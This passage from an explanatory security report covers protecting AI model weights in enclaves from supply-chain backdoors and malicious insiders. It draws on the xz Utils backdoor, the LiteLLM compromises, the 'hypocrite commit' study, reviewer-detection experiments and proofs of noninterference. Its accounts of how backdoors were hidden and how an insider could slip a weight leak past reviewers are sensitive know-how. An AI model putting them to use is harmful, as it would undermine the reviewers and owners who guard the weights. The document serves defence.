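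A build system can also look for this kind of behaviour automatically. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes Foreman, a tool that limits which files each step of a build may read. Compiling a program should not normally require its test data, so the researchers set Foreman to warn them if the compile step opened anything in the test folder. On the corrupt version of XZ Utils, Foreman flagged exactly the two files that held the malicious code. The researchers wrote this rule knowing where the payload was, but it is sensible for most projects. The team using a library should write the rule, since a malicious maintainer could write one that permits the attack.

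### Malka's two builds

Lins and colleagues conclude that distributions should close the gap between release archives and source repositories. Distributions could build directly from the repository, or hosting services could encourage maintainers to generate release archives through a public, automatic process. They also note that a reproducible build doesn't help if it starts from a compromised archive. Of about 61 Debian packages on which popular internet servers depend, they found that only ten used the archive that the hosting service generates from the repository. For nine others, they couldn't establish exactly where the code came from.

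Building from the repository isn't always possible. NixOS often uses repository snapshots, but it had built XZ Utils from Jia Tan's archive. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) attributes this to a circular dependency. The repository version needs a tool called Autoconf to generate its build scripts, and building Autoconf requires XZ Utils. The archive already includes the generated scripts, so it can be built without Autoconf.

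Malka, who later led the work on the strip attack, therefore proposes building XZ Utils twice. NixOS would first build it from the archive, as before. Once the other tools were ready, NixOS would rebuild it from the repository and compare the results. The comparison would ignore harmless differences, such as extra manuals, and flag only those that change the finished library.

His first trial on the corrupt release found nothing. The two libraries were identical, because the backdoor didn't activate on NixOS. He then changed a setting so that it did, and the library from the archive came out at 258 KB instead of 210 KB. In other words,

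build(A) = build(R) on NixOS, but build(A) ≠ build(R) where the backdoor activates.

Malka admits that his title is "a little bit catchy". NixOS would not have detected the backdoor in its normal builds, but a distribution the backdoor targeted could have. An enclave team would therefore need to compare the two builds under the exact conditions it uses to build its own image.

The method also needs reproducible packages. XZ Utils was reproducible in all 17 historical versions of NixOS that Malka tested, and a later study listed on his *Publications* page found that up to 93% of Nix packages were reproducible in 2024. The first copy of XZ Utils must also be unable to tamper with the second build. Malka thought such an attack would be extremely complex. Sixteen months later, he and his colleagues demonstrated a similar attack through `strip`, so defenders should do the second build on a machine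 that has never run the suspect release.

### Judging the people instead

Przymus and Durieux put more weight on how projects choose and supervise maintainers. They suggest checking new maintainers' backgrounds, sharing control of important projects among several parties and looking for unusual changes in a contributor's behaviour. But they concede that the warning signs in Jia Tan's record also fit an enthusiastic, skilled volunteer, and a project that treated every such volunteer as a suspect would lose help it badly needs.

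They also expect language models to make false credibility easier to build. Jia Tan spent much of their time on translations, documentation fixes and compiler warnings, all of which are simple to automate. AI agents could now do this work for many projects at once, so a long record of useful small contributions is weaker evidence of good faith than it was in 2021.

Lins and colleagues discuss requiring maintainers to prove their identity, as Debian does through in-person meetings. This would deter people who fear prosecution, but a thief can steal an identity, and a government can bribe or threaten the real owner. Lins and colleagues make a better case for paying maintainers. A well-funded maintainer has more time to review code, is less likely to hand control to a stranger and costs more to bribe.

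The technical checks are more reliable because they don't require anyone to guess a contributor's motives, but they would not have stopped Jia Tan entirely. If distributions had built only from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to put the script there. Many more people could then have read it, but somebody would still have had to notice it. On 28 February 2024 Jia Tan disabled a security feature of XZ Utils through a small typo in the public repository. Collin is recorded as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably missed the typo.

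### The same attack on a loader

Suppose the loader's image contains a compression library with a backdoor like this one. The loader's own source is clean, and its reviewers see only a new version number and hash for the library. The team approves the new measurement as it would after any update. The key server then releases the weight key to the loader, and the library can read the key because it shares the loader's memory.

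Freund's discovery would be harder to repeat in a production enclave, because nobody can attach debugging tools to it. The team should run each new image outside the enclave with dummy weights, and compare its speed, memory use and network traffic with the previous version's. This is more likely to catch clumsy backdoors than careful ones, and Freund found signs that the xz code was designed to make analysis harder.

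The risk grows with the number of dependencies. If each of n dependencies has an independent chance q of a malicious takeover in a given year, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With an illustrative q of 0.1%, 20 dependencies give a risk of 2% and 200 give 18%. Real attackers choose their targets, though, and look for projects that are widely used and poorly staffed. XZ Utils had about ten active people in its chat channel. An attacker may need only one such project among 200 dependencies.

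### Two compromises of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets developers call many companies' AI models through one interface. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that in the first attack, on 24 March, two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI, found that the code stole credentials and spread through clusters of servers. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner in its build process. The company's official container image was not affected because it used pinned dependencies.

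The second attack, in October, went through the official release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account. In May somebody accidentally published a master key, and the company recognised the mistake but never revoked it. On 10 October an intruder used the key to steal an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and then stole two engineers' tokens. The intruder redirected the release process to a malicious repository, started a release as one engineer and approved it as the other. LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published version 1.107.0 on 21 October. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan et al., 2026), describes credential theft and a function for loading further code. The company froze the PyPI release after less than two hours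 and removed the container images about an hour later.

LiteLLM had tightened its release process after the March attack, including by moving releases to a separate repository, according to a post on PyTorch's Korean forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026). Releases normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but Wang reports that the company relaxed that rule a few days before the v1.107.0 attack to publish fixes faster. Requiring two approvers gives little protection if one intruder can act as both. For a loader, both approvers should use hardware keys that no online token can replace, and no single administrator should be able to switch the rule off.

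An attested build would have exposed the switch of repositories only if somebody had compared its source hash with the hashes of the versions LiteLLM's engineers had reviewed.

A loader does not need LiteLLM, so neither attack would have put code into a well-designed enclave. The engineers who build the loader are more exposed. If one of them had installed the October version, the thief could have taken credentials for the loader's repository or build server. Teams should therefore keep AI development tools off any machine that can change, build or approve the loader.

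### Pinning versions and delaying updates

Pinning dependencies by hash would have prevented an automatic switch to any of LiteLLM's bad releases. Pinning by name alone is weaker, because a publisher can move the name to another file. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that in October the container labels "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to infected images.

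Pinning can also preserve a backdoor. In August 2025, well over a year after Freund's warning, the security company Binarly reported that 35 images on Docker Hub, a public store of container images, still contained the xz backdoor. Some were old Debian images, and other developers had built further images on top of them. Debian left its own online as historical artefacts, arguing that the backdoor was very unlikely to be usable in a container. That is probably true, since containers rarely run an SSH server. But a team that pinned one of these images by its hash would keep receiving the backdoor, and every hash check would succeed. Teams that pin dependencies therefore need to check their pinned versions regularly against reports of compromised ones.

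Reverting to an older version may not remove all of an attacker's changes. Debian replaced 5.6.1 with 5.4.5, which has no known backdoor, but the attacker, Jia Tan, had been publishing the project's releases since 5.4.2. Collin later had to review almost three years of commits to find out what else Jia Tan had changed.

Many teams wait before they install a new release, in the hope that somebody else will find any problem first. How long they would have had to wait varies greatly:

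| Compromised release | Time until warning or removal |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October 2026 | Less than 2 hours |
| XZ Utils 5.6.0 | 34 days |
| SolarWinds Orion | About 9 months |

Waiting a week before adopting a new release protects against easily noticed malware that steals every password it can reach, but a week would not have been long enough for XZ Utils. Waiting also works only if other people use the release sooner. Freund found the backdoor because he was running a development version of Debian, and if everyone had waited five weeks, the delay would have achieved nothing. A backdoor that activated only in one company's loader might give early users nothing to notice, however long the company waited.

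Waiting to update leaves known flaws unpatched. Once a project publishes a security fix, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong with the old version. An enclave that handles customers' prompts may pass hostile input to a vulnerable library, and a flaw there could expose the weights just as a backdoor could. A team that delays every update by 35 days gives attackers that long to exploit each published flaw.

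A better policy is to let routine releases wait for weeks, since most of them add features the loader doesn't need. For an urgent flaw, the team can apply only the lines that fix it to the version it has already reviewed, then read those lines and rebuild. This patch is usually far shorter than a full release. Urgent fixes still need the full approval procedure, even at night or on a weekend. LiteLLM relaxed its rule to get fixes faster and lost that protection in the same week.

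### Removing dependencies

The attack on SSH depended on the server loading liblzma, a library it didn't need. On 29 February 2024, five days after the release of 5.6.0, a developer proposed that systemd's library should stop loading liblzma automatically. The developer didn't know about the backdoor and was trimming unnecessary dependencies. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March, and Cox believes that it would have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it. Cox also cites the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who suggested that the coming change may have forced Jia Tan to hurry. If so, the change may have contributed to the mistakes that exposed the backdoor.

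The SSH developers then removed the rest of the dependency chain. The modified servers had loaded systemd's whole library just to send one short message that the server had started. In April, Solar Designer (2024) reported in *Re*, a follow-up to Freund's warning, that the developers had written their own code for this message, so distributions no longer needed the library. Przymus and Durieux list similar cuts in other projects.

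Loader teams can do the same by asking what each library is for. If the loader never opens an xz file, liblzma shouldn't be in the image. If it uses a large library for one small function, the team may be able to write that function itself, which coding agents have made much easier. The new code needs review too, and nobody should write their own encryption to avoid a well-tested library. The same question applies to build tools, since LiteLLM apparently lost its credentials in March through a scanner that wasn't part of its product.

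### Auditing and isolating the rest

No team can read all of PyTorch before every release, but it can review the changes. Lins and colleagues point to Cargo Vet, a tool for the Rust language that checks a project's dependencies against a list of audits by people the project trusts, which lets several companies share the work. Each audit should cover the exact archive that the build uses, because an audit of the repository would have missed Jia Tan's script.

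Language models can help find backdoors in compiled code. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested two models on the 79 functions that differed between compiled versions of XZ Utils 5.4.7 and the backdoored 5.6.0. Both GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini ranked the malicious functions among the five most suspicious, but only GPT-5 correctly judged the update malicious. The xz backdoor was famous, so the models may have learned about it in training, and a test on one known attack is little evidence about false alarms. Newer models should do better. This extra check is worth running on every update to the loader's libraries because it is inexpensive and works even when the source looks clean.

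The team can also limit what a corrupt library can reach. Lins and colleagues recommend running risky libraries in separate processes with few permissions, as web browsers and Android do for code that handles untrusted files. A decompression library in its own process inside the enclave could not read the weight key from the loader's memory. This separation reduces speed somewhat and, more importantly, requires splitting up a program that its developers wrote as one piece. It doesn't suit PyTorch or the GPU libraries, which have to handle the weights directly, but the team can at least run them in a process without network access and have a small, carefully reviewed program send out the answers.

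## Harmful code that reviewers accept

Jia Tan kept the script that activated the xz backdoor out of the public repository, where a reviewer might have read it. An insider could instead submit a weight leak as part of an ordinary change to the loader, disguised as an honest mistake. If the reviewers approve the change, the leak becomes part of the source S. Independent rebuilders will then get matching measurements, an attested build will correctly link the program to that source, and a fully bootstrapped compiler will translate the leak like any other code. The team therefore depends on its reviewers to catch the leak.

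### Flawed patches sent to Linux

In August 2020, Wu and Lu, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, tested whether Linux kernel maintainers would accept harmful patches. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, defines a "hypocrite commit" as a small change that fixes a minor problem but introduces a serious one. This concerns enclave teams because an enclave that is a whole virtual machine usually runs a Linux kernel.

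Wu and Lu describe their procedure in a later set of answers to critics, *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)* (2020). They found three real but minor bugs and wrote a flawed fix for each, changing fewer than five lines. They emailed the fixes to the maintainers under false identities. Whenever a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and supplied a correct one.

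Their paper concluded that the attack was practical, and a leading security conference accepted it. The IEEE S&P'21 Program Committee (2021) later examined the patches and found the evidence much weaker than that conclusion suggested. Five patches had come from two anonymous addresses. One had nothing to do with the study, and another was correct after all, so the maintainers accepted it. They accepted none of the three flawed patches, though not necessarily because they had noticed the planted bugs. The committee called the paper's description ambiguous and in places misleading.

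Three patches are too few to estimate how often maintainers accept such patches. Even if maintainers accepted 60% of them, they would reject all three about 6% of the time (0.4³).

In a study of past mistakes, Wu and Lu found 138 known kernel vulnerabilities that came from fixes of fewer than 30 lines, 9.8% of the vulnerabilities they could trace. One lasted five years. For one type of change, they calculated that maintainers caught only about 19% of a common kind of memory error. Programmers made these errors by accident, but an attacker could introduce similar ones on purpose.

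### The ethical dispute and the kernel audit

The researchers experimented on maintainers without their consent. When Lu posted a summary of the paper in November 2020, security researchers objected, and Linderud, Torres-Arias and colleagues asked the conference to reconsider. Wu and Lu had not consulted their university's ethics board before the experiment. The board later decided that the study was not research on human subjects, but the conference committee found that the board had received too little detail. The committee also criticised the deception and the risk of putting bugs into critical software. It thought a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as useful and much less risky.

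In April 2021, further poor patches from the same group led Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, to ban the whole university from contributing. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says the group had sent these patches in good faith. In their withdrawal letter of 26 April, Wu and Lu (2021) wrote that they did not want the paper to be a model for other researchers.

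Kernel developers then reviewed 435 of the university's earlier contributions again. Wheeler, in a comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), counted 85 people who had helped. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results: 349 contributions were correct, 39 still needed fixing, and later changes had already fixed another 25. The share that had passed review with a fault was therefore

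(39 + 25) / 435 ≈ 15%.

The university says its researchers submitted all of these in good faith, and many of the faults may have had nothing to do with security. Still, the audit is better evidence of what kernel reviewers let through than the experiment that prompted it was.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now say that research on developers must be opt-in. An AI company can meet that standard when it tests its own code reviewers. The reviewers would agree in advance that planted flaws may appear at some point during the year, and someone outside the team would keep a list of the flaws and block any release that contained one. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the University of Minnesota researchers said they had not asked permission because the maintainers would have been on the lookout. A company would benefit from that alertness, since reviewers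 who expect planted flaws are also more likely to notice real ones.

### Inspection software for two rival countries

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write C code that looked trustworthy but secretly did something harmful. Scott Craver, a professor at Binghamton University, had run the contest since 2005. That year he worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that tries to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction.

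The task came from arms control. Two countries agree to dismantle warheads, and each wants proof that the other is destroying real ones. A radiation scan would provide that proof but would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design, so the countries build a detector that compares the scan with a reference and reports only "yes" or "no". Contestants wrote the comparison code, which had to work correctly in general but give a false "yes" under conditions that the host country could arrange. Short, readable code scored higher, as did a flaw that its author could pass off as an innocent error.

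Linus Åkesson of Sweden won the Underhanded C Contest with a program that Craver describes as "completely innocent, simple, short and readable" in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*. The judges knew that every entry was malicious, so the contest doesn't measure how often ordinary reviewers would miss malicious code. But the result does show that a team can't assume short, tidy code is safe. In the contest's *FAQ*, Craver concludes that software needs more code review.

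Like the detector, an enclave's loader handles secret data, and parties that distrust each other have to agree on its code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the model owner and the service provider could own the loader's source jointly, so that both can audit it. But the owner would look for leaks of weights and the provider for leaks of its customers' data, so the two audits may include only one serious search for a weight leak.

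Functional tests wouldn't make up for what reviewers miss. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), inspectors under New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, mainly checked that neutron detectors responded to a known source and did little or no testing for tampering in the detectors' software. Åkesson's program would probably have passed a similar functional check, because the contest's rules required entries to work in ordinary use.

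### How often reviewers find a planted flaw

Controlled experiments give better estimates. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review a change of about 140 lines. The change contained one of two security flaws, both caused by a failure to check input. One exposed the program to a well-known attack on databases, and the other let users benefit from entering a negative number.

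Reviewers found the textbook flaw much more readily. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Many now found it, but 60 participants (41%) still did not.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether instructions help reviewers find security flaws. The 150 participants were divided into four groups and given code whose two flaws were an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak encryption method. The first group got no special instructions. The second was told to look for security problems, the third also got a general security checklist, and the fourth got a short checklist written for these two flaws.

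Reviewers who were asked to look for security problems were eight times as likely to find a flaw, and also giving them either of two checklists did not significantly improve detection. If that figure is a ratio of probabilities, at most one in eight reviewers without the instruction found a given flaw, though the share could have been higher if it is a ratio of odds, which such studies often report.

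A loader team can apply this result with little effort by asking every reviewer to look for ways the weights or the key could leave the enclave. Reviewers who aren't asked may never consider the possibility. The 2021 paper cites a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

These experiments may underestimate professional reviewers, who know their own code and have more at stake than volunteers in an online study. But the planted flaws were of well-known types, and an insider would choose one that is harder to recognise.

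### AI authors and AI reviewers

AI agents increase how much code people have to review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects on GitHub. A pull request is one or more proposed changes that others can review before they enter a project. By the end of the study, 17% of accepted pull requests contained traces of AI-written code, and the true share must be higher because many authors who use AI leave no trace of it.

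Over the same period, human reviewers formally reviewed a smaller share of pull requests and wrote fewer comments per thousand changed lines, whether or not AI wrote the changes. AI-written changes got less review than others, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, but a loader team would be unwise to assume so.

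AI reviewers can make up for some of the lost attention. They can read every change with the same security instructions and don't get tired at the end of a long patch. But there is little evidence on how well they would catch a deliberate leak. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) studied review agents on real pull requests, using measures such as merge rates and signal-to-noise ratio. These help show whether an agent is useful to developers, but an agent could do well on both and still miss a rare, deliberate flaw. GPT-5's success with the xz backdoor is more relevant, though that was only one attack, and a famous one.

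A company could measure this directly by including its AI reviewers in the planted-flaw tests. It should use at least two models from different developers, because copies of one model are likely to miss the same things. It should also withhold the exact review instructions from the people whose code is under review, so that an insider can't use those instructions to test code in advance.

AI-written code also makes it less clear who the author is. If an engineer tells an agent to change the loader and then approves the result, the records may show two participants even though one person controlled both the request and the approval. The team should count whoever instructed the agent as the author and require approval from other people. An AI reviewer's approval should be in addition to theirs.

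### Two-person approval

Requiring two people to approve each change helps only if both of them read it. Let d be the chance that one reviewer notices a particular flaw. Two independent reviewers notice it with probability

1 − (1 − d)².

In the 2021 experiment, 59% of participants had found the flaw by the end, after a warning. For reviewers without security instructions, the 2022 result suggests 12.5% at most, if the eightfold figure refers to probability. These rates give a rough idea of how much the second approval is worth:

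| Who approves | Chance of noticing the flaw |
|---|---|
| Two alert reviewers | 83% |
| One alert reviewer, one who approves without reading | 59% |
| Two reviewers without security instructions | 23% |
| One reviewer without instructions, one accomplice | 12.5% |
| Two accomplices | 0% |

The 83% figure is optimistic because reviewers with similar training tend to overlook the same things, and each may check less carefully knowing that the other is also checking. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues report that most earlier research linked more reviewers to more secure software, but a study of Chromium contradicted that finding.

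An insider can also try more than once. If reviewers spot a flaw that looks like an honest mistake, they will probably ask the author to correct it and think no more about it. With an 83% chance of detection each time, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is

1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 61%.

The team should therefore record every serious flaw that review catches, and recheck an author's earlier changes when a pattern appears, as the kernel developers did with the university's patches. It shouldn't treat these records as proof of guilt, because honest programmers also make such mistakes.

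Code authors should not choose their own reviewers. If a computer picks two people at random from ten and one of the ten is an accomplice, it picks the accomplice 20% of the time, and the other reviewer is still honest. A small loader team may not have ten qualified people, so it should borrow reviewers from other teams. At least one reviewer should have no stake in the release date.

The approvals also have to come from two real people. The LiteLLM intruder started a release as one engineer and approved it as another. Digital signatures on code changes would help, but *Attributing Open Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* found that 95.4% of the users it examined in important GitHub projects had never signed a change. A company can require its own staff to sign with hardware keys, but it can't require this of the developers of every library it uses.

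### Less code in a safer language

A small loader that rarely changes gives an insider fewer chances to add harmful code. It also lets reviewers reread the whole program before each release. If they read only the changed lines, they may miss a flaw created by a harmless-looking new line combined with old code elsewhere.

At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read a 5,000-line loader in 25 hours. The Linux kernel had more than 28 million lines when Wu and Lu studied it, and reading it at the same rate would take about 70 working years. An enclave that contains a whole virtual machine should therefore use a kernel stripped of every driver and feature the loader doesn't need, although nobody on the team will read all of the stripped kernel either.

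Harmful code is also easier to hide in some programming languages than in others. Wu and Lu's attack assumed a project written in an unsafe language such as C or C++, where a program can use memory that it has already released. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent most errors of this kind. Craver writes that he chose C over Java for his contest because C allows so many low-level mistakes.

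A memory-safe language doesn't prevent a program from sending a secret to the wrong place. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave their reviewers Java code, and both flaws worked in it. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in marked sections, so the team should ban those sections from the loader or review them separately. The main benefit of a memory-safe language is that reviewers can spend less time on memory errors and more on where the data goes.

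### Keeping the key away from the network

A team that already runs PyTorch and the GPU libraries without network access can go further and divide the enclave's program into three isolated parts:

| Part | Weight key | Unencrypted weights | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key handler | Yes | Yes, while decrypting | Key server only |
| Inference code | No | Yes | None |
| Gateway | No | No | Users only |

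The key handler obtains the key, decrypts the weights, passes them to the inference code and erases the key from memory. The inference code computes answers. The gateway receives prompts and sends the answers out after checking their format and length. The key handler and gateway can be small programs in a memory-safe language, and the team can review them completely.

A corrupt inference library then never has the key and can't leak it. The library must also be unable to request attestation, or it might get the key from the server the same way the key handler does. It could still try to leak the weights in its answers, but an egress limit would slow that down.

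The isolation depends on the enclave's operating system, since all three parts run on it. A flaw in the kernel could let the inference code read the key handler's memory. Running the parts in separate enclaves would be safer, but slower and harder to build. The key handler would also have to send terabytes of decrypted weights to the inference enclave over a protected connection.

### What a proof could cover

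A computer-checked proof like CompCert's can rule out certain flaws for every input, once programmers have stated precisely what the code must or must not do. Such proofs have historically taken too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

A team could, for example, prove that its loader never makes a memory error, whatever input it receives. That would rule out many of the accidental flaws that an insider might imitate. It would not stop an insider from writing a loader that sends the key to an attacker through ordinary code, because that code needs no memory error. To rule that out, the team would have to prove that the loader doesn't leak the key, and it is hard to define exactly what counts as a leak.

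Let W be the weights, k the key that encrypts them, x the users' prompts and r the random numbers the model uses to choose its words. Let send(W, k, x, r) be everything the loader sends out while it serves users. The strictest rule would be

send(W, k, x, r) = send(W′, k, x, r) for any two sets of weights W and W′.

Computer scientists call this noninterference, meaning that changing the secret must not change anything an outsider can see. No useful loader can satisfy it, because a different model gives outsiders different answers.

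The strict rule does work for the key. If the owner encrypts the same weights with a new key k′, the answers should stay exactly the same:

send(W, k, x, r) = send(W, k′, x, r).

A loader that put even one bit of the key into its output would break this rule for some pair of keys. Messages to the key server need a separate rule because the loader has to send the encrypted data key there.

The weights need a weaker rule that allows the intended answers and nothing else. Let F(W, x, r) be the answers that the model should give. The rule is then

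if F(W, x, r) = F(W′, x, r), then send(W, k, x, r) = send(W′, k, x, r).

If two models would give the same answers to these prompts, nobody outside should be able to tell which one is running. A loader that attached a piece of the weights to an answer would violate this requirement, because that piece could differ between the two models.

Such a proof is worth something only if the random numbers come from a source that the loader can't influence. Otherwise, the loader would have some choice over its answers. The definition of "send" also has to include error messages, logs and the timing of replies, because the proof covers only the outputs that the definition includes. An insider could weaken the definition, so at least two people should approve every change to it. That is easier than reviewing the whole program if the definition fits on a few pages.

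Even a perfect loader reveals something about the weights through its answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a system for secret models also needs defences against users who try to reconstruct the model from those answers. A proof about the loader cannot provide these defences, because such users use only answers that the rule permits.

Proving the weaker rule for a complete AI system is probably still too ambitious, because F would have to describe billions of arithmetic operations on GPUs whose compilers and libraries are partly closed. The key rule is a much better place to start, because in the three-part design a team would need to prove it only for the key handler and the isolation around it, which a small verified kernel such as seL4 could provide. The compiled key handler must also match the source that the proof describes, so the team still needs a trustworthy compiler and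 an independent rebuild.
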